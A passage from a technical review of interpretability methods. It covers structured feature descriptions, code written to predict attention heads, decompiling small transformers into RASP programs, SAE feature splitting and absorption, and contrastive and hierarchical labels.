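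The entries can also overlap. The list for another neuron contains the token "Rolla", the names of towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so the last entry includes the other two. Counting the entries would give this neuron three meanings when it may have one. An earlier method gave it a single label, which said that it fires on certain American cities in contexts that suggest a place or an institution. That label may be more accurate.

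### Fields for context and exceptions

A list separates a component's meanings but does not record where each one stops applying. Human experts often want to record this. In the collection that McCann studied, 70 features had an added note, and 39 of those notes had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". A pipeline that keeps only the label loses these qualifications. A record with separate fields for the trigger, the context and the exceptions would keep them, and would also show when the explainer had found no exceptions.

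*SAGE*, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), comes close to such a record. Its prompt requires the explainer to list the patterns in a feature's top examples and then write four numbered hypotheses. One must consider what might not activate the feature, and at least one must be a negative control, a case where the feature should stay inactive. GPT-5 then writes test sentences for each hypothesis, the software runs them through the subject model, and GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis based on the activations.

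One feature in Gemma 2 2B shows the benefit. Neuronpedia's label mentions multithreading synchronisation, the coordination of several processes in a program, and especially locks. SAGE tested sentences such as "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activation. As a record, its description would be:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | "lock", "RLock", "mutex", "synchronized" |
| Context | Program code that coordinates threads |
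| Exceptions | "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" in ordinary language |

A semantic regex could express this with a context, because the exceptions all lie outside program code. Other exceptions need their own field. SAGE describes a feature in Qwen3 4B that fires on the common noun "amnesty" but not on "Amnesty International". The semantic regex language has no NOT, so it cannot exclude the name directly. For another feature, Neuronpedia's label covered English negative contractions in general. Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so SAGE narrowed the description to "can't".

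Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's labels on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy by having a model write sentences from each description. A sentence succeeded if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the feature's top examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 59% for SAGE and 30% for Neuronpedia's labels. The correlation between simulated and real activations differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels.

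The larger gain is on the measure that most resembles SAGE's own procedure, which writes sentences and checks whether they activate the feature. Most of this gain probably comes from these experiments rather than the form of the answer, since SAGE's final descriptions are free text. The fields matter mainly because they require the explainer to propose cases where the feature should stay inactive, which the top examples alone would not suggest. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also report better explanations with a multi-component format, but they combined it with a new step-by-step method of revising explanations.

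Recording every exception makes descriptions harder to read. SAGE describes one Gemma 2 2B feature as an "m-final subword detector" that ignores capitalisation and subject, then ranks five vowel and letter combinations by how strongly they activate it and adds an occasional exception for "em" inside words. All of this would help a researcher predict the feature's activations, but "word pieces ending in m" would be more useful to someone looking through thousands of features.

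## Executable programs

Unlike a semantic regex, a program that runs on the text alone needs no language model to interpret it, so everyone who runs it gets the same prediction. Researchers can have a language model write code that imitates a component's behaviour, or they can translate the network's weights into code and delete the parts that don't affect its output. Code that imitates a component may predict its behaviour well but work differently inside. Code translated from the weights follows the network's own steps, but so far researchers have managed this only for very small networks.

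### Writing a program for every head

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) produced a Python function for every attention head in four language models. Each function takes a sentence and returns a table with one row and one column per token. The entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The function therefore describes which tokens a head attends to, but not what it copies from them.

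Hayes and colleagues ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention of every head. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed each with its pair of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For one GPT-2 head, the list included a weight of 0.998 from "followed" to itself and 0.975 from "said" to itself. They asked for a function that would reproduce the pattern on new sentences, and suggested looking for rules based on position, grammar or both.

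Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then wrote the function, which could use Python libraries that label parts of speech and grammatical relations. Software ran each function and scored it by the IoU between its predicted attention and the real attention, or zero if it crashed. After that, Claude revised the function once, using a prompt that showed real and predicted attention side by side for the sentences where the function did best and worst. The software kept whichever version scored higher on held-out sentences.

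The four models have 1,664 heads in total: 144 each in BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, 704 in TinyLlama 1.1B and 672 in Llama 3.2 3B. The model calls cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

### One program and its score

Some heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one. A short program for such a head, simplified from the form that the prompt asks for, might be:

```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
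    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1.0            # the first token can only attend to itself
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1.0    # every other token attends to the one before
    return tokens, A
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real head has this attention on "The cat sat down":

| Current token | Attention to "The" | Attention to "cat" | Attention to "sat" | Attention to "down" |
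| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1.0 | | | |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| sat | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| down | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The IoU for attention adds up the smaller of the two tables' values in each cell and divides by the sum of the larger values. Here the smaller values add up to 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.2 and the larger ones to 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 4.8, so the IoU is 3.2/4.8 = 0.67.

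Every row in both tables adds up to 1, so if the program puts a share s of the attention in the right place, the IoU is s/(2 − s). In the example, s is 0.8 because the tables agree on 3.2 of the 4 units of attention.

The round of correction might show that the head always leaves a little attention on the current token and the first token. A revised program that gives 0.8 to the previous token and 0.1 to each of these two has an IoU of 0.86. An entirely wrong program that sends all attention to "The" still scores 0.40, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second can attend only to itself and the first. These two tokens inflate the score less in longer sentences.

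### How well the programs fit

For each head, Hayes and colleagues report a score for the program that Claude wrote from that head's own attention and a score for the best program in a library of all the programs written for the same model's heads. The main text and the appendix give different average scores for the best program, and it is unclear why.

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program, appendix |
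| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.79 | not given | not given |

An IoU of 0.61 means that roughly 76% of the attention is in the right place, and 0.79 means roughly 88%. The programs beat three simple baselines, two that sent attention to random tokens and one that spread it evenly.

The average scores in the main text rise with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models have more heads, so each head can have a narrower job that is easier to describe. Part of the rise may come from the number of candidate programs, which was 704 for each TinyLlama head and only 144 for each GPT-2 head. This can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.2 has slightly fewer programs than TinyLlama but a higher score. However, the appendix describes Llama's fits as generally moderate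 and contrasts them with closer matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the trend.

The method did badly on BERT, where most heads had a low IoU. BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so there are more patterns to distinguish. Hayes and colleagues also think that predicting missing words from both sides produces more complex attention than predicting the next word. In one example, the program made each token attend to itself, which the real head did not do.

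### Replacing attention with code

Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads' attention tables with the programs' outputs, leaving the part of each head that determines what to copy unchanged. They first replaced the heads whose programs fitted best. On stories like those used to write the programs, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models that predict the next word.

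They compared this with two other treatments of the same heads. One gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had received these programs. This comparison is harsh because attending to the wrong tokens adds wrong information to the model, which can be worse than adding none. The paper's own check also showed that the categories were not cleanly separate.

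Deletion, which sets a head's output to zero, is the more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, after which the programs did better.

Hayes and colleagues also tried six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect. They report that replacing up to 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy, and conclude that the method can almost completely capture the functional role of up to that share of heads. But each set had 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the test could easily miss a small loss.

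### Does a good fit explain the head?

The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for another head. This was true of 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%). If programs were matched to heads at random, about one head in each model would get its own program, so a TinyLlama head's own program was the best one for it no more often than chance would predict.

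Hayes and colleagues answer that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. This is a fair reply about prediction, since a program that predicts a head well on new sentences is no worse for having been written about a different one. But the good scores came from searching a large library of programs, after Claude's attempts to describe TinyLlama's heads from their own attention had averaged an IoU of only 0.28. The descriptions also can't distinguish heads that share a program, just as identical labels can't distinguish features in McCann's collection.

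Many of the shared programs are very simple, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, especially in the early layers, are best described by a program that attends mainly to the first token. Interpretability researchers call such a head an attention sink. Even when a head has nothing useful to copy, its attention must go somewhere, and the first token often receives it. Hayes and colleagues caution that programs in this category can treat other tokens differently, so the label "first token" may hide differences between heads.

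A program such as "attend to the first token" may accurately describe a head that hardly matters, which would explain why deleting heads often did as little harm as replacing them with programs. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 scored nearly the same with programs as with deleted heads until about half of its heads were replaced or deleted, and TinyLlama until about a third. GPT-2's accuracy on these questions with 30% to 40% of its heads replaced is therefore no evidence that the programs captured what the heads do.

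Hayes and colleagues accept much of this. They interpret the earliest replacements in TinyLlama as attention sinks that the model can nearly do without, and suggest that small gains in accuracy after a few replacements may resemble the effect of removing unneeded heads. But they argue that programs do better than deletion once the replacements reach heads that detectably affect the model. They add that heads unnecessary for prediction are still worth explaining, because explaining them may show how a model will generalise.

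The perplexity results support the programs better than the questions do, since in two models the programs beat deletion at every level. Even in those models, the gain is hard to interpret because the experiment lacks a control that gives every head the same first-token program. That control would show how much of the advantage over deletion comes from knowing where each head looks and how much comes from merely keeping the head's usual output. Without it, the experiment shows that code can replace the attention of many heads, but not that each program identifies what is distinctive about its head.

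### Programs for neurons and features

Few researchers have applied this method to neurons or SAE features. No published system appears to write general-purpose code that predicts their activations in a language model and test that code on a large scale. Token-pattern graphs and the decision trees for Othello neurons come closest, because software can run both. However, the graphs match only stored sequences, and the trees need exact facts about the board.

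Some researchers use code to study features but still describe them in prose. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent loads an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, runs test sentences through it and revises its hypotheses based on the activations. The output is a short explanation in ordinary language.

An older benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023), shows what writing such programs would involve. It contains more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of neural networks and have known workings. A language model could call a function on any input, look at the output, and try other inputs before describing the function. For functions on numbers and on strings, it also had to write Python code that reproduced the function.

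GPT-4's code succeeded for 33% of the numeric functions, where success meant a squared error below a tenth of the function's average squared value. It succeeded for 23% of the string functions, where the code had to give exactly the right output on test strings. GPT-4's prose descriptions of the same string functions scored 82%, but on a much easier test in which another model read the description and picked the matching example out of three, so guessing would score 33%.

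Errors in a program are easy to find because anyone can run it. In one case, the hidden function fell from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and saw outputs of 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but it wrote code that puts the drop between −6 and 0 and therefore returns 0.7 at 5. A vague sentence saying that the function "falls from a high value to a low one" would have been correct.

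These success rates are out of date because language models have become much better at writing code since 2023. A more lasting difficulty is that neurons often respond to meaning. Schwettmann and colleagues imitated such neurons with a language model that rated how strongly a word was associated with a concept, such as road transport, and asked only for prose descriptions of these functions. A program for this concept would need a long list of words or a call to a language model, and the call would bring back the judgement that code was supposed to remove. Attention heads suit programs better because many of them depend on position, which code can compute exactly.

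Programs would suit some neurons and features just as well. One line of code can describe a neuron that fires on a closing bracket followed by a colon, and a few lines can describe SAGE's "m-final subword detector". No one seems to have measured what share of features a short program can predict as well as a sentence can.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Language models like GPT-2 are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. To translate a transformer into code, researchers need a programming language whose instructions correspond to these parts. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. RASP programs work on whole sequences at once, using two kinds of step.

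An elementwise operation changes each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. If `indices` is the sequence 0, 1, 2, then `indices + 1` is 1, 2, 3. Information moves between positions only through a pair of instructions, `select` and `aggregate`, which together act like an attention head. `select` compares two sequences and marks which positions each position should read from, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. If each position reads from itself and all earlier positions, aggregating 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20.

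This program reverses a word:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. The output is "yeh". RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer runs the same number of layers on every input. Weiss and colleagues intended RASP for tasks that people can already program, and do not expect anyone to write a good language model in it.

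*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers know each network's algorithm in advance. Several projects have tried to recover the programs from these networks. However, networks trained in the ordinary way are not built to mirror a program.

### Decompiling a trained transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from normally trained networks. Its version of the language, D-RASP, differs from the original RASP mainly in `aggregate`, which uses softmax weights, as real attention does, instead of a plain average.

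The method first translates the network exactly into a program. Each token enters the network as the sum of one vector for its identity and one for its position, so the program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. An attention head's score for a pair of positions then splits into four parts, one for each pairing of a variable at the current position with a variable at the earlier one. Each part becomes a `select` instruction with its own matrix, which the software calculates by multiplying the network's weights. The matrix that compares tokens with tokens has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read its entries directly. The rules for attention features use the same kind of calculation with pairs of SAE features.

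Transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides each internal vector by a measure of its spread. No fixed matrix can do this, so Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant. They prove that the program computes exactly the same outputs as the network if this replacement changes nothing.

An exact translation of a deep network is too long to be useful to a reader, because every route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable, and the number of routes multiplies with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a network with four layers of four heads each becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

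The next stage removes most of the lines. The software attaches an adjustable gate to each part of the program and trains the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the outputs close to the network's. It works through groups of lines first, so it never has to write out all 16 million. It then tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with a simple one from a library, such as "the earlier token equals the current token". Huang and colleagues count decompilation as a success if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of random inputs. An input counts as a mismatch if even one position is wrong. The programs for both most-frequent-character networks shrink to three lines. The program calculates how frequent each character has been and gives the highest score to the most frequent one.

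### A four-line program for brackets

One of the networks learned strings of properly nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one, and at most four brackets open at a time. At each position it had to output every symbol that could legally come next. Its program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
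prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages over all positions so far. The result is the share of each symbol in the string, including a start marker that occurs exactly once. The second line applies a learned function to these shares, and the last two turn the function's output into a yes or no for each symbol.

The library had no simple equivalent for the learned function. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by feeding it sample inputs. The function allows "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows "b" if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and it allows the string to end if the numbers of "a"s and "b"s are equal.

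After "aaab", the string including its marker has five symbols, with shares of 0.6 for "a", 0.2 for "b" and 0.2 for the marker. The difference between the shares of "a" and "b" is 0.4, which is less than 0.8, so another opening bracket is legal. After "aaaa", the difference reaches 0.8, so only a closing bracket may follow. The network has no direct count of open brackets, but the marker's share gives the string's length because the marker occurs only once.

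Another program copies a list in which no item repeats. Its first step records at each position which token came just before, like the previous-token head above. Its second step finds the position whose previous token equals the current token and copies the token there. If the list is 7, 3, 9 and the network has just written 3, the program finds the position that follows 3 and outputs 9. Researchers had already found heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models. Here the procedure was obtained from the weights without anyone suggesting it.

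### Where decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithms, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on longer strings.

| Tasks | Networks that worked on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not | Of these, decompiled |
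| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithms that failed were addition, copying a list with repeated items, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of ones). Huang and colleagues do not regard these cases as failures of the method. According to an earlier theoretical conjecture, a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. On this view, a network that breaks down on longer strings probably relies on many special cases, and there is no short program to find.

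This can't always be the reason, because the networks for five formal languages generalised but did not decompile. The method worked for nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not 3, although the same short algorithm would solve all of them. The network for depth 3 depended on true layer normalisation, so it may have used a simple algorithm that the method could not extract. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm.

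Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for all eight algorithms, but they chose the best network for each. When they trained ten networks per task with the same settings and different random starting weights, decompilation worked for 56 of the 80. It worked for all ten on both the most frequent character task and sorting. It worked for only one of the ten on a counting task, where the network must write out the numbers between two given ones, and that network was also the only one that generalised to longer strings. Two networks for another task were decompiled although they did not generalise, so the link between decompilation and generalisation is strong but not exact.

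Huang and colleagues also tested six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of the lengths they had trained on but poor on longer ones. Only three of the six could be decompiled, even when the program had to match the network only on the training lengths.

The method has not been applied to a full language model. Huang and colleagues think one short program is unlikely to express everything a language model learns from varied text, including grammar and world knowledge. They consider it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks, and their main evidence is the induction heads. The method also assumes an older way of encoding position, which GPT-2 uses but most recent models do not.

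### Networks designed to become programs

Before anyone decompiled ordinary networks, researchers trained special ones that convert easily into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), by Friedman, Wettig and Chen, restricts a transformer so that each part can only perform operations that can be written in Python. The network stores information in separate named variables. Each attention head compares two of them by a learned rule, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table. Training begins with mixtures of all the options and gradually forces the network to settle on one. Software then converts the result into a program. The paper reports that the networks did poorly on longer inputs and often failed to learn perfect solutions that a person could write by hand. It also raises the question of whether large programs are any easier to understand than the networks.

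In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retested these programs on nine tasks. Earlier tests had measured the share of correct tokens, which can be high even when most complete answers are wrong. For addition, the best program got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of whole answers. Forcing a network to settle on single options can also destroy what it has learned. One partly trained network solved 90.5% of addition problems, but the program extracted from it at that point solved 14.2%.

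The clearest benefit of having a program was that Lee and colleagues could find and explain an error that the test set had missed. The program had to replace each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, and it scored 100% on the test set. Software that searches for counterexamples then found that the program gave 6 for every item in a list of seven 4s. They could see from the code that it had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7.

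They then ran a second network with the same design on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000, which a random test can easily miss. Five networks trained with more examples of high counts made no errors on these lists. A prose label such as "counts repeated items" would have fit both the faulty program and the corrected ones.

A program can be hard to understand even when every line is readable. Another task was to list items from most to least frequent, so the right answer for 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 is 4, 3, 1. The program answered 4, 4, 1. It counted the four 4s correctly, but then multiplied the count by learned weights that took 8.6 points from the score for answering 3 and only 1.4 from the score for answering 4. Lee and colleagues could trace this mistake, but they could not work out the program's general method for ranking items. Much of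 what the program does depends on a table of numbers that the code just looks up.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a system that derives Python code from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state. MIPS approximates that state with whole numbers, searches for short formulas that reproduce how it changes, and combines the formulas into code.

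Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, applied the idea to a restricted transformer whose internal variables are single numbers. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS produced a perfect program for 21 and the new method for 20. The new method also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. These rates come from a favourable selection of tasks, since Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules their formula search could not express.

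One of their programs checks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code is full of constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, but it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

### Different programs with the same behaviour

A program that matches a network's answers may describe an algorithm that the network does not use. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the larger of the last two numbers, it used arithmetic. When they removed the layers that do arithmetic, it learned to give the same correct answers by attending to the larger number and copying it.

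In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) deliberately built networks that do the same task with different algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 different networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. No test could reliably identify a network's algorithm from its answers alone, but comparing the networks' internal representations did separate the sorting networks from the counting ones.

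Decompilation has some protection against this problem, because each line of the final program comes from a part of the network, and the software removes parts without adding new ones. But the software can stop removing parts at different points. Nine of the ten networks trained to reverse a list could be decompiled, and they produced four different programs. Huang and colleagues note that changing the strength of the preference for short programs can also change the program, though the results are often similar in practice.

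Claude wrote the Python functions for attention heads from examples of attention, without seeing the weights, so there is less assurance that the functions follow the same rules as the heads. For example, a function might closely match a head's attention by using a grammar parser to find each verb's subject, while the head follows a cruder rule, such as attending to the most recent capitalised noun. In simple stories, the two rules will nearly always pick the same word. They would differ only in a sentence such as "The dog that chased Tom barked".

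## Describing families of related features

One program can fit many attention heads, and one label can fit many features, so an accurate description may not show how a component differs from similar ones. This problem grows with the size of an SAE's dictionary, because a large dictionary often has several features where a small one has one. Some researchers have therefore begun to describe features in relation to one another, but these relations depend partly on the SAE's training.

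### One feature becomes eleven

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the smallest has one feature for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Many features in the two larger SAEs never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Not counting these, the larger SAEs are about 2.7 and 11 times the size of the smallest, so in this one case the number of San Francisco features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the SAE.

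Suppose a model's internal vector is (1, 0.3) for tokens about San Francisco in travel writing and (1, −0.3) for those in local news. A single SAE feature with the direction (1, 0) reproduces only the first number and leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 on every token. Two features, one for each kind of token, leave no error. Splitting the feature therefore lets the SAE reconstruct the vectors more accurately while still using only one feature per token.

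The label "San Francisco" fits the single feature perfectly. After that feature splits in two, the label predicts 1,000 firings for each new feature, but one fires in only 600 of those cases and the other in 400, so the label's precision falls to 0.6 and 0.4. With eleven equally common features, it would be 0.09 for each. The label is still true of all eleven, but a reader can no longer use it to predict when a particular one fires.

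### When a special case takes over

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated it with artificial data in which a general concept appeared in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE they trained had enough features to represent each concept separately, but it learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one fired, and a specific feature whose direction combined both concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them correctly.

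For 1,000 inputs, with each concept at strength 1 and the two directions at right angles, the two solutions compare as follows.

| Solution | General feature fires | Specific feature fires | Total firings | Sum of activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate features | 250 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Absorption | 200 | 50 | 250 | 271 |

Both solutions reconstruct the inputs exactly, but the sum of activations is lower with absorption. On its 50 inputs, the specific feature needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, while the two separate features need 1 each. SAE training often penalises this sum, which favours absorption. After absorption, a label that names the general concept has a precision of 0.8, because it predicts that the general feature fires on 250 inputs and the feature is silent on 50 of them.

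Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 3 appears to mean "starts with S" and identifies such tokens with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A second feature, which fires on variants of the word "short", fires instead. The second feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's is, but the second feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that information. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than switching off any other feature, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

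The obvious labels for both features are therefore incomplete. The label "starts with S" needs an exception for "short", and the label "the word short" omits that the feature also represents the word's first letter. The exception makes sense only to a reader who knows that the dictionary has another feature for "short".

Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely silent and one other feature has by far the largest effect. But all the results concern the first letters of words, where software can check the answer, and the rate may differ for concepts such as deception. Splitting was milder in the same tests. One SAE had separate features for tokens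 starting with "L" and with "l", which are easy to describe and may be more useful than a single feature.

### Descriptions that separate a feature from its relatives

A contrastive description states what distinguishes a feature from the features most like it. To write one, a researcher finds these similar features, for example by comparing directions, and collects near misses, which are texts where a similar feature fires but the feature being described does not. The explainer then looks for a condition that holds in the activating texts but not in the near misses. In the invented example, "San Francisco" holds in both sets of texts, while "San Francisco in travel writing" holds only in the activating texts.

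The test uses new texts of both kinds and is much like the one McCann proposed for features that share a label. A scorer reads the description and picks the texts that should activate the feature.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* shows why ordinary labels may fail such a test. One SAE for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B has about 32,000 features, five of which have labels that mention coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to match each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café feature, and measured how strongly all five features fired on each set. The table gives the rescaled total activations.

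| Feature, by its label | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
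| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels separated the features, the largest number in each column would belong to the feature its terms were chosen for. This is true of two columns, general coffee and cafés, while random labels would get one column right on average. The terms for cultural significance activated the general coffee feature almost four times as strongly as the feature they were chosen for. The paper concludes that the labels cannot distinguish these features.

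The labels fail this test, but the features may still be distinct. The test had only ten terms per feature, and its examples were isolated words and phrases. In a further test with short phrases, the feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone. It fired mainly on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". The general coffee feature fired on "coffee" and related words with or without such a context. The original label left out this context, which separates the two features, and gave only their shared topic. A contrastive description of the drinks feature could be "what someone drinks, after 'cup of' or 'drank', whatever the drink", and the word "coffee" alone would be a near miss.

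Features with identical labels can also behave differently. The study found three features labeled "references to coffee" in layers 6, 19 and 29 of the same model. They fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when the researchers amplified them. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Semantic regexes would also hide these differences if the explainer gave all three features the same one.

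### How well people do on near misses

The human test in *SAEExplainer* measures something close to contrast, because annotators had to reject a text that was similar to the activating one but did not activate the feature at all. Annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with labels from a Claude model, 37.33 with labels from a GPT model and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels. If they guessed whenever a label was not enough to choose between the texts, and half of those guesses were right, SAEExplainer's labels were enough for about 75% of the features and Neuronpedia's for about 24%.

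SAEExplainer is a language model that writes a label for a feature from its direction. During training, it proposed six labels for each feature, another model wrote four texts from each label, and software measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. SAEExplainer was then trained to prefer the label whose texts activated the feature most over a plausible label whose texts activated it less. The paper calls the losing labels "hard negatives", but they are labels rather than texts, and the explainer is not shown any near-miss texts.

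This training rewards labels that lead to strongly activating texts and does not penalise a label for omitting other things that activate the feature. A label that is too narrow can do well both in training and in the human test. The researchers acknowledge this kind of trade-off between high activation and a feature's broader meaning. For example, a text written from the label "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'" activated the feature more strongly than any on record, but that does not show whether the word also activates the feature outside film titles.

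Some of the labels distinguish between related features. For two features with similar directions, SAEExplainer labeled one as firing on the verb "has" and the other as firing on "have" in various forms, particularly "have" and "had". Neuronpedia's labels were "phrases indicating possession or ownership" and the word "have" in various forms, which don't make clear which feature fires on "has".

Researchers seem to use near misses more often to test descriptions than to write them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses them only in its tests and scores them separately from random inactive texts. The difference between the two scores is a useful measure of how much of a description applies to the whole family and how much is specific to the individual feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, shows its explainer the images with the lowest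 activation as well as the highest. The lowest-activation images are usually easy contrasts. For a feature that fires on corgis, a picture of a motorway would have low activation, but a picture of a greyhound would be more informative.

### Descriptions that a child inherits

A hierarchical description describes a general feature, the parent, and then describes each special case, or child, as the parent's description plus a condition. For San Francisco, the parent would be "San Francisco" and the children "in travel writing" and "in local news". Readers can start with the general description and go into detail only where they need to, and the common part is written once instead of eleven times.

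This format also provides near misses, because a text that activates one child is a near miss for that child's siblings. A researcher can limit the test of a child's extra condition to texts where the parent fires, so that the shared topic does not inflate the score. This test does not establish whether the child belongs to that parent.

The usual evidence for this is that the two fire together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the measure activation coverage:

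coverage = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

If a child feature fires on 50 tokens and the parent feature fires on 49 of them, coverage is 0.98. Researchers accept the pair if coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

Cao and colleagues found that high coverage is not enough to show that one feature is the parent of another. One feature fired on 20% of tokens with no interpretable pattern, and most narrower features had perfect coverage with it. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were special cases of this, but a third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the supposed parent fired only weakly. If the third feature's description inherited from the parent's, it would wrongly present political parties as a kind of word about time.

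To exclude such pairs, they added a condition on directions. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires and treated the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

score = min(probe · child, probe · parent)

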